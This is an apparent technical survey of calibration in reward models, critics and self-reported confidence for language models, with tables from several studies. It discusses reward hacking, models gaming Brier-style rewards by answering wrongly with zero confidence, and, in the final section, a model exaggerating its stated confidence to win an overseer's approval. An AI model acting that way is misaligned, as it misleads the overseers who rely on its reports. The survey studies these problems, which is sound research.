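*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the success probability of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. Nobody can observe it directly, but a tester can give the same partial solution to the policy many times, let it finish each time, and count the correct answers. If 6 of 16 continuations succeed, the estimate is 6/16 = 0.375, with a standard error of

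√(0.375 × 0.625 / 16) ≈ 0.12

The true probability could easily be 0.25 or 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, so 64 would reduce it to 0.06 and 256 to 0.03. Alayan suggested the same test for single chess positions but thought it would take too much computing time. For language models, researchers now run it on thousands of partial solutions.

The result applies to one policy under one set of conditions, including how randomly it samples words and how long its answers may be. It also differs from whether the latest step is correct. A weak model can write a correct first step on a problem it almost never solves, and a strong model can recover from a mistake. The usual training labels record only whether the step is correct, so a high score may be right about the step and still be far too high as a forecast of success.

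### Forecasts that suit a stronger solver

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how far process reward models overestimate success. They had six language models write eight solutions to each problem, then sampled eight continuations after every step of each solution. They compared the share of correct continuations with the scores of three process reward models (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B). The problems came from MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, a much harder American competition with 30 problems a year.

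The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Qwen reward model before and after recalibration, next to the share of problems each solver gets right in a single attempt. The two R1 solvers are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

| Solver | MATH500 solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
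| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 3% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 76% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Overestimation accounted for most of the error, including at least 96% of the Brier score on AIME. On MATH500 the error was largest for the two weakest solvers, and for five of the six solvers it was larger on AIME than on MATH500. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation grows with weaker solvers and harder problems. Within AIME, however, the error was smallest for the weakest solver and largest for the two R1 models. Perhaps the weakest solver's work looks bad enough for the reward model to give it a low score, while the R1 models write plausible work that still fails.

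A process reward model scores a partial solution using the problem and the steps so far, without information about which model will write the rest. It therefore gives a half-finished solution one score, even though a strong model might complete it correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. Treating that score as the weak model's chance of success is like using Stockfish's curve to forecast a game between amateurs. Chess developers handle this by fitting a separate curve to each group of players or by including the players' ratings in the forecast. Reward models can similarly be recalibrated for each solver, as Park and colleagues appear to have done.

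### Recalibrating with a cautious estimate

The first corrections tried were temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. These methods often helped with the weakest solvers, where nearly every score was too high. But they give the same correction to every partial solution with the same score, and corrections fitted on MATH problems generally worked badly on AIME.

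Park and colleagues therefore retrained a small part of the reward model itself, using partial solutions to 500 other MATH problems. The retrained model can take into account the type of problem and how far the solution has progressed. It gives three outputs, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. If the output for quantile β is r and the observed success rate is p, the penalty is

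β(p − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β)(r − p) if r is too high

With β at 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Raising r slightly adds 1 − β to the loss, per unit of increase, for every case below r and subtracts β for every case above it. These changes cancel when a fraction β of the cases lies below r, which makes r the β-quantile. The 50% output serves as the forecast, and the 10% output as a cautious lower estimate.

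Recalibration reduced the ECE in all twelve cases in the table. It fell to 0.004 for the weakest solver on AIME, but that solver almost never succeeds, so forecasting 0% every time would do about as well. A version of the ECE that weights every bin equally, however few forecasts the bin contains, was still between 0.13 and 0.40 on AIME, so some of the rarer, higher forecasts remained far off.

Eight continuations also give only a noisy estimate of the success rate. When the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18, and this noise adds 0.03 to the Brier score of even a perfect forecast. It also lowers the 10% output. If every partial solution of some kind had a 20% chance of success, 17% of them would have no success in eight tries, so the 10% quantile of the observed rates would be zero.

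*Know What You Don't Know* also reports a "positive" Brier score, which penalises only overestimates, and so does *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026). Forecasting 0% for everything gets a perfect score, so the measure is informative only alongside the ordinary Brier score. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) criticises the three-output design because its outputs can cross, with the 10% estimate above the 50% one. It instead learns a single curve that gives every quantile and keeps them from crossing.

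### Deciding how many attempts to make

Park and colleagues use the cautious estimate to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching a target C therefore takes

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For a target of 99%, this means 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. Overestimates are expensive in this use. If the reward model gives 90% and the true probability is 10%, the formula asks for two attempts, which contain a correct answer only 19% of the time.

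With a limit of 64 attempts and the original Qwen scores, the rule allotted barely more than one attempt per problem, so accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt. With the recalibrated scores, it used 23% to 64% of the full budget on MATH500 and came within 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of the accuracy of always sampling 64 attempts. On AIME it used over 90% of the budget, so it saved little.

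The formula assumes that someone can identify the correct answer once a model has generated it, which requires good ranking as well as calibration. ReasonEval was initially better calibrated than the Qwen reward model, but using it to choose among 64 answers from R1-Qwen reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 76% to 63%.

### What the value function is trained to predict

Developers usually train a process reward model once, but in reinforcement learning they must keep updating the value function as the policy changes. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate the value after every token (a word or part of a word). If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, this value is the probability that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

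In the simplest version, training changes the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, which is the final reward minus the critic's estimate. If the critic's estimate was 30% and the solution succeeded, the advantage is +0.7, and the policy becomes more likely to produce those tokens. If the estimate was 95%, the advantage is only +0.05.

The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the final reward, just as AlphaZero's value output learns from game results. This squared error is the Brier score, so the best estimate is the true probability of success under the current policy. But every token of a response gets the same label, so a 4,000-token solution gives the critic 4,000 training examples and only one result. This is a more extreme version of the problem in game engines, where positions from the same game share one result.

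Developers can reduce this noise by bootstrapping, which means training the critic partly on its own later estimates. A setting called λ controls the mixture. At λ = 1 the target is the actual result, and at λ = 0 it is the critic's estimate after the next token. In between, the weight on the result shrinks by a factor of λ per token, so with λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens to go, the result has a weight of about 0.6% and the critic's estimates make up the rest. If the critic gives an 80% chance of success to a kind of late step that succeeds half the time, it also learns to overestimate the earlier steps that lead there. Leela's developers faced the same feedback when they trained on search values instead of results.

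### A target that moves

The correct value of a partial solution changes when the policy changes. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a limit on this change. If the old and new policies' probabilities differ by at most ε at each decision (in total variation, the share of the time the two policies would choose differently if their choices were matched as closely as possible), and L decisions remain, the value can change by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 0.1% and 500 decisions left, that is 0.39. Most changes are probably much smaller, but a tiny change to the policy could still make old estimates badly wrong, especially early in a long solution. A critic trained with bootstrapping also has to correct its estimates for later steps before its estimates for earlier steps can become accurate.

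*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic and applied it to the policy's responses as training continued. In healthy training runs, its ability to rank successful responses above failed ones did not change significantly, but the best cut-off between predicted success and failure moved between 0.33 and 0.64. A calibrated forecast would keep that cut-off near 0.5, assuming the best cut-off is the one that classifies the most responses correctly. The critic therefore appears to have kept its resolution and lost its calibration. Its ranking clearly worsened in only one run, in which the share of responses that the policy finished fell from 36% to 2%.

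Regular updates can prevent this drift. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains an estimator on the policy's internal activity and updates it throughout training. Every 40 steps, the researchers compared its predictions with the results of eight new responses per prompt, and its error stayed stable.

A frozen forecast can also stay fairly well calibrated when the new responses are similar enough to the old ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured their frozen reward on 25,600 answers that the policy produced as it changed during a training run. Its ECE was 0.074, about half the 0.141 of a more conventional judge built from the same model, and its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The exception, described earlier, was the run restricted to problems the policy had mostly failed. This reward also has an easier task than a critic, because it scores finished answers,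 whose correctness doesn't depend on what the policy writes next.

### How accurate learned values are

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) compared a critic's estimates with the average outcome of 256 continuations sampled from the policy, DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition problems. By the end of training, only 65% of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of that average. For most of training, the critic was close to chance at identifying the best of five next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors also grew as a solution progressed, perhaps because the early steps resembled ones it had memorised.

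Yet the critic had scored well on a standard check, explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in results a critic accounts for. Its score was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score high just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that gives every step of a problem the policy's success rate on that problem has an explained variance of 0.81, even though it can't tell good steps from bad ones.

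Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of nine sampled continuations, and 70% to 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. An average of nine can't come that close to a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by 0.056. Most partial solutions must therefore have been almost certain to succeed or fail. These easy cases also make the critic's 65% look better than it was. Sampling made each training step slower, but the policy reached PPO's best accuracy in less time overall.

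Critics still had similar problems in 2026. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) also used 256 continuations per partial solution, with newer Qwen3 policies. The mean squared error of a PPO critic generally grew over the course of the response and reached about 0.15 near the end, a typical error of about 39 percentage points. At that stage, the critic gave a successful response a higher value than a failed one 78% of the time.

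Their own critic also reads two other attempts at the same problem, with labels showing whether each succeeded. This reduced the squared error near the end to 0.05 and raised the ranking accuracy to 94%. Developers have these labels during training because they know the right answers, but a user with a new problem doesn't have them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether critics' estimates move in the same direction as the success rate over the course of a response. They measured the success rate by sampling 128 continuations at each of nine points along each response, about 5.9 million in all. In one response, the false claim that an equation has only one solution reduced the success rate by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by 4. Across all responses, the PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the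 last, which is no better than chance. Even a perfect critic would score below 100%, because many of the changes are smaller than the sampling error.

Their remedy uses Bayes' rule. Each new token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as likely in successful continuations, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance rises to 75%. A second such token raises the odds to 9:1 and the chance to 90%. In log-odds, the multiplications become additions, so the new critic outputs one number per token, adds these numbers, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. They train it with log loss against the final result.

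With the policy held fixed, the new design got 52.7% of directions right, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Yet policies trained with it did much better. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% accuracy on the main mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5% with ordinary PPO. A critic can evidently help in training even when its individual forecasts are too poor to treat as probabilities.

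### Rewarding honest confidence

A language model can also forecast its own success by stating a confidence after it answers. The usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives it no reason to state the confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence q:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

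p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps this reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, its probability for each option can serve as its confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple reward for this case. The model picks an option at random according to those probabilities, and its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, training on this reward moves the model in the same direction as training directly on the Brier score, at half the rate. This method works even when only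 the chosen option's result is known.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Adding the Brier term reduced the ECE to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

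Most of the gain on the first task came from better calibration rather than better resolution. The Brier score was 0.21, while stating 62% for every answer would have scored 0.235, so the stated confidence only modestly separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence. The same problem occurs if the Brier term has too much weight. If the weight is k, a model that is correct with probability p and honestly states p as its confidence has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). At k = 2, this is negative when p is between 0 and one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

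Log loss has the same flaw at a weight of 1, even though it is a proper scoring rule. A model that has a 50% chance of being right, and reports it honestly, gets an average of 0.5 for correctness and a penalty of 0.69, so it would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues give a general condition for rewards that score confidence with a proper scoring rule. When stated confidence is near zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier term of weight k, the correct answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k can't exceed 1. With log loss, the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero, so no weight is safe unless the developer also restricts the range of confidence.

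They tested the prediction by training Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions that sometimes lacked the relevant paragraphs, as in the experiment above.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
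| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two rewards with too large a penalty caused the largest relative drops in accuracy on the hard questions, as expected from the thresholds. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but by only about one percentage point or less on the original questions with no paragraphs removed. Limiting the confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 and giving log loss a weight of 0.19 avoided the problem.

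Rewards that all make reporting honest confidence optimal can still lead to different errors, because training doesn't reach the optimum exactly. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the opposite. Models trained with the first kind were generally less overconfident than those trained with the second. On one set of mathematics problems, confidence was well calibrated both with the plain Brier term, which penalises the two errors equally, and with the reward that most strongly favoured underconfidence.

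### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues also used six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, to test the models trained on the paragraph questions. The average ECE was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the Brier term. A separate network trained to judge the ordinary model's answers had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions but 0.24 on the new ones. Training with the Brier term gave the best calibration on unfamiliar questions, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is far too large for someone who needs to rely on the stated number.

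A model's stated confidence can be checked without an answer key. If a question has only one correct answer, the model's confidence in all the different answers it gives should sum to at most 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and added up the average confidence in each distinct one. The sums were close to 1 on questions like those used in training. On other datasets they were often above 1, so the model was giving high confidence to answers that couldn't all be right.

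## What choosing the highest score does to calibration

An engine plays the move with the highest estimate, which may be highest only because the engine overrates that move. The estimate for the move it plays therefore tends to be too high, even if the estimate for each move is right on average. Suppose two moves each give a 60% chance of winning, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be five percentage points too high or too low. At least one estimate is 65% three times in four, so the higher of the two averages 62.5%. With 20 such moves, the highest estimate is almost always 65%.

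In minimax, the search picks the lowest estimate on the opponent's turns, which creates a downward bias that can partly offset the upward bias from picking the highest. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses from a language model has no such opposing step. Decision analysts call the upward bias the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

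### The best of a hundred

Suppose a response's quality and the reward model's error are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages √2 × 2.51, or 3.55.

The score is the sum of quality and error, which have the same distribution. Given a score of s, each therefore has an expected value of s/2. On average, the chosen response has a quality of 1.77 and an error of 1.77.

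| Candidates | Score of the chosen response | Its quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing the highest score works here, since a random response has an average quality of 0. But the chosen response's score overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. The chosen response is also worse than the best candidate, by 0.73 when there are 100 candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments after an experiment, treats the overstatement and the shortfall as separate problems and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

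### When selection adds no bias

If every score is halved, the same response still has the highest score, but that score now averages 1.77, which is exactly the response's average quality. The two averages match because halving calibrated the scores. For example, responses with a new score of 1 have an average quality of 1.

This holds for any distribution. Let candidate i have quality Qᵢ and score Tᵢ, and assume that

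- the expected quality given the score equals the score, E[Qᵢ | Tᵢ] = Tᵢ
- the candidates are independent of one another.

Let I be the candidate with the highest score. The scores alone determine I (with ties broken at random). The other candidates' scores carry no information about Qᵢ, so its expected value given all the scores is still Tᵢ. This is true of every candidate, including the one chosen, so

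E[Q_I | T₁, …, T_N] = T_I

Averaging both sides gives E[Q_I] = E[T_I], so choosing the maximum adds no bias. The proof doesn't depend on any special property of the maximum, so it also works for choosing the second-highest score.

The engine in the opening example fails the first assumption. Among moves with the same true chance of winning, its estimates average out to that chance. But calibration requires that moves with the same estimate win at the estimated rate, and the moves this engine puts at 65% win 60% of the time.

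Independence is unnecessary if the score already accounts for all the relevant information. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this version in a proof. If each response's score is its expected quality given all the comparisons in the training data, then for any policy that chooses responses based on those comparisons, the average quality of the chosen responses equals their average score.

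### Why reward models rarely meet the conditions

Candidate responses to one prompt aren't independent, because they share the prompt. Suppose half of all questions are routine and half are tricky. On routine questions, 50% of the answers score 0.8, and 90% of those are correct. On tricky questions, 10% of the answers score 0.8, and 30% of those are correct. All other answers score 0.2, and 20% of them are correct. Out of 200 answers, 100 to each kind of question, 60 score 0.8 and 48 of those (80%) are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

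If a developer samples 50 answers per question, nearly every question of either kind has at least one answer that scores 0.8. The chosen answers are correct 90% of the time on routine questions and 30% on tricky ones, or 60% overall. Half of the chosen answers come from tricky questions, although these questions supplied only a sixth of all the answers that scored 0.8. The developer could have detected the problem from the other candidates' scores, because a question on which only five of 50 answers score 0.8 is probably tricky. A recalibration curve that took the share of answers scoring 0.8 as a second input would correct the forecast.

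Testers also have the least data on the highest scores. The highest-scoring of 64 responses falls in the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 does so 99% of the time. Suppose a reward model gives these top 1% of responses a 95% chance of being correct, and all of them are wrong. This adds less than 0.01 to the expected calibration error, but it makes nearly every best-of-500 choice wrong. A test set of 10,000 responses contains about 100 from the top 1%, enough to find the fault if the tester examines them separately, but only about one from the top 0.01%.

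The third problem is the shift in a policy's responses during training, described earlier. Best-of-N limits this shift because it can't make any response more than N times as likely. If the policy writes a response once in a million attempts, best-of-100 will select it at most once in 10,000 selections, while reinforcement learning can make it common.

### Ranks are not probabilities

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "calibrated" in a different sense in *InfAlign*. They sample 100 responses to each prompt from a reference model and replace a response's score with the share of the 100 that it outscores, counting ties as half. A response that outscores 90 of the 100 gets a "calibrated reward" of 0.9.

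Ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so they remove the arbitrary constant that preference training leaves for each prompt. But the ranks of the reference model's responses always spread evenly between 0 and 1, however many of the responses are right. If all 100 answers to a hard problem are wrong, the top one still gets a rank near 1. A rank of 0.9 means only that the response has a 90% probability of outscoring a random reference response under the same reward model.

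Balashankar and colleagues conclude that a reward model for helpfulness is miscalibrated because its scores on ten prompts don't match the ranks. By that test, a model that scored every answer at its exact probability of being correct would usually fail too.

Ranks can still be useful in training. When developers plan to use the policy with best-of-4 selection, in theory it helps to pass the ranks through a steep function such as e^(10 × rank), which puts most of the reward on the top responses. This improved best-of-N win rates over the best competing method by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and 8% for summaries. A larger reward model judged the responses, and it agrees with people's recorded preferences about 77% of the time. Ranks based on 100 samples can be off by as much as 0.14, according to the study's error bound, and they can't separate the top 1% from the top 0.1%.

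### Checking the top of the score range

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, look at the top of the range directly. Let u be a response's position in the score ranking for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let g(u) be the average true quality at that position. The highest of N responses has a position with density N·u^(N−1), so

average quality of the chosen response = ∫₀¹ g(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

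As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. If g rises over the whole range, more candidates never hurt. If g falls near u = 1, best-of-N can improve at first and then get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, even though nobody has trained the policy on the scores.

Whether g turns down depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose quality is 0 for a bad response and 1 for a good one, and the score adds an independent error. A bad response then scores 5 if its error is 5, and a good one if its error is 4. The table shows how many times more likely a good response is to score 5 than a bad one, under three error distributions.

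| Error distribution | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 290 million |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, higher scores are stronger evidence of quality, so best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger and the gains level off. Student's t errors have heavy tails, so huge errors are fairly common. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-N eventually does no better than choosing at random. It can do worse than random, even with normal errors, if bad responses have larger errors than good ones. In one simulation with such errors, best-of-N declined even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

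The audit that Gui and colleagues propose needs responses whose correctness is known. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model. For each combination, they took the average correctness of the four highest-scoring responses and subtracted the average correctness of all responses. A negative result means the high-scoring responses are less correct on average than randomly chosen ones.

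They then based a budget rule on the audit. If the result was negative on one half of the data, they limited N to whichever value from 1 to 32 worked best on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They used the other half to test whether the limit helped.

Six of the 65 combinations had a negative result, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by N = 32. Three others lowered correctness as soon as there was more than one response to choose from, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in those six combinations and 0.85 points over all 65. A method that sometimes picks lower-ranked responses did about as well.

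Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the audit. Given one case where the limit clearly helped and one where it didn't, the audit rated the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. The first case also had lower ranking accuracy 97.2% of the time, and the difference between the two rates could be chance. Unlike ranking accuracy, the audit indicates which values of N are at risk. The study included only one programming benchmark, so it can't show whether code in general is the problem, and a curve that rises up to N = 32 could still fall at larger N.

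Passing the audit doesn't show that a reward model's scores are accurate probabilities either. The audit uses only ranks, so a model could pass it while giving a 99% chance of correctness to top responses that are right 60% of the time.

### Penalising unusual responses

When every score has the same amount of error, calibration changes the forecast but not the choice. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, one response scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. The expected quality is the score divided by the sum of 1 and the error variance. This gives 0.75 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice.

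Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate this unreliability from how unusual a response is. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activity, then subtract a constant multiple of its prediction error from the score. The small network predicts badly on responses unlike its training data, so those get a large penalty. Such penalties are called pessimistic because they lower uncertain scores in case they are too high.

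The researchers trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B at the best N and at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model: best, N = 512 | Penalty alone: best, N = 512 | Both: best, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
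| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, and combining it with the reward model worked best. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone, so using the reward model's scores made the results worse. On BigBench-Hard, which isn't a math benchmark, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 responses reduced accuracy to 1.7%.

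Part of the gain may come from formatting, since the prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty would presumably also lower the rank of a correct answer reached by an unusual method. The gain also depends on what the small network learns to predict. When it learned to predict a random network's activity instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% on GSM8K.

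These results look much worse for best-of-N than those of Gui and colleagues, who also tested GSM8K, with up to 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B. They found no statistically clear decline when their four reward models saw both question and answer. One of the four, a Skywork model with a billion parameters, is among those whose accuracy fell in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The same reward model can therefore be safe to maximise over one policy's responses and unsafe over another's, although the larger N may also explain some of the difference.

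### Overoptimisation, then and now

Reward overoptimisation occurs when raising the score lowers the true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard early measurements in 2023. Aouad and colleagues recount that Gao's team used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell.

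In the normal example above, the highest score also grows roughly as the square root of the divergence. The highest of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N), and the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100. The example doesn't show this fall because its errors are normal and equally large for all responses.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 to find out how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their learned reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

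That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly, and going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds no more than going from 3,000 to 30,000 did. Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain that is proportional to

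√(min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed divergence and p is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, so a developer should let the policy move further only as the data grows.

The peak is the most favourable point on each curve, and developers normally lack the gold scores needed to find it. The experiment also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments in which an expert model provided the true reward. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, overoptimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

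Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). When there is a separate reward model, repeatedly retraining it on new human feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less.

### Is the policy an adversary?

A policy trained against a reward model resembles the program that learned to beat KataGo by capturing rings of stones. Both train against a network with weaknesses that rarely show up in ordinary data, and the network may have new weaknesses after it is retrained.

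The Go adversary was rewarded for winning games. KataGo's 99% forecasts were a side effect, and the adversary would have earned the same reward if KataGo had correctly forecast a loss. A policy trained against a reward model is rewarded with the score itself, so an overestimate raises its reward just as a real improvement does. In this respect, training against a reward model targets calibration errors more directly than the Go attack did.

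In other respects the policy is less of an adversary. Go is a zero-sum game, so the adversary could gain only at KataGo's expense. A policy can raise its score by writing better responses as well as by exploiting the reward model's errors, and the rising part of the overoptimisation curves shows that its responses do improve at first. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, whereas the Go adversary had no such constraint. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, while a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning receives only scores.

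Failures are also harder to notice than lost games. When a policy exploits a preference-trained reward model, its scores keep rising, and no one sees the problem until they check the responses by other means.

### An impossibility argument

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues that selection and training can corrupt a model's reports of its own confidence. In the paper's setting, a model states how likely its action is to succeed, and an overseer approves the action if the stated confidence is high enough. The paper proves that the model can't always choose the most useful action while also reporting its true chance of success and getting approval.

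Suppose the overseer approves an action only if the model reports at least an 80% chance of success, and the most useful action succeeds 60% of the time. If the model honestly reports 60%, the overseer will reject the action. The model can get approval only by exaggerating or by choosing a safer, less useful action.

Suppose a model is penalized by the squared difference between the chance of success it reports for an action and the true chance, and gains b if the action is approved. Reporting 80% when the true chance is 60% brings a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, so the model benefits from exaggerating to win approval whenever b is above 0.04. An overseer who knows b can allow for this. If b is 0.01 and only actions with at least an 80% chance should go ahead, the overseer can require a report of 90%. The model will then report 90% when the true chance is between 80% and 90%, but when the chance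 is lower, the penalty for exaggerating will exceed b. The right actions are approved, although some of the reports are false. Once b exceeds 0.04, even a requirement of 100% lets through some actions with less than an 80% chance.

The result depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which every report must equal the true chance. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold under the ordinary definition. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on half its tasks and 70% on the rest. If it reports 82.5% every time, it is perfectly calibrated on average and always meets the 80% requirement. But like forecaster A's constant 60%, its reports don't help the overseer decide which tasks to stop.

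The theorem also requires tasks on which the best action falls short of the threshold. If a model exceeded 80% on every task, there would be no conflict. Exaggeration also helps the model only if approval earns a reward. Otherwise, honest reporting is the best strategy, even though it leads to some refusals.

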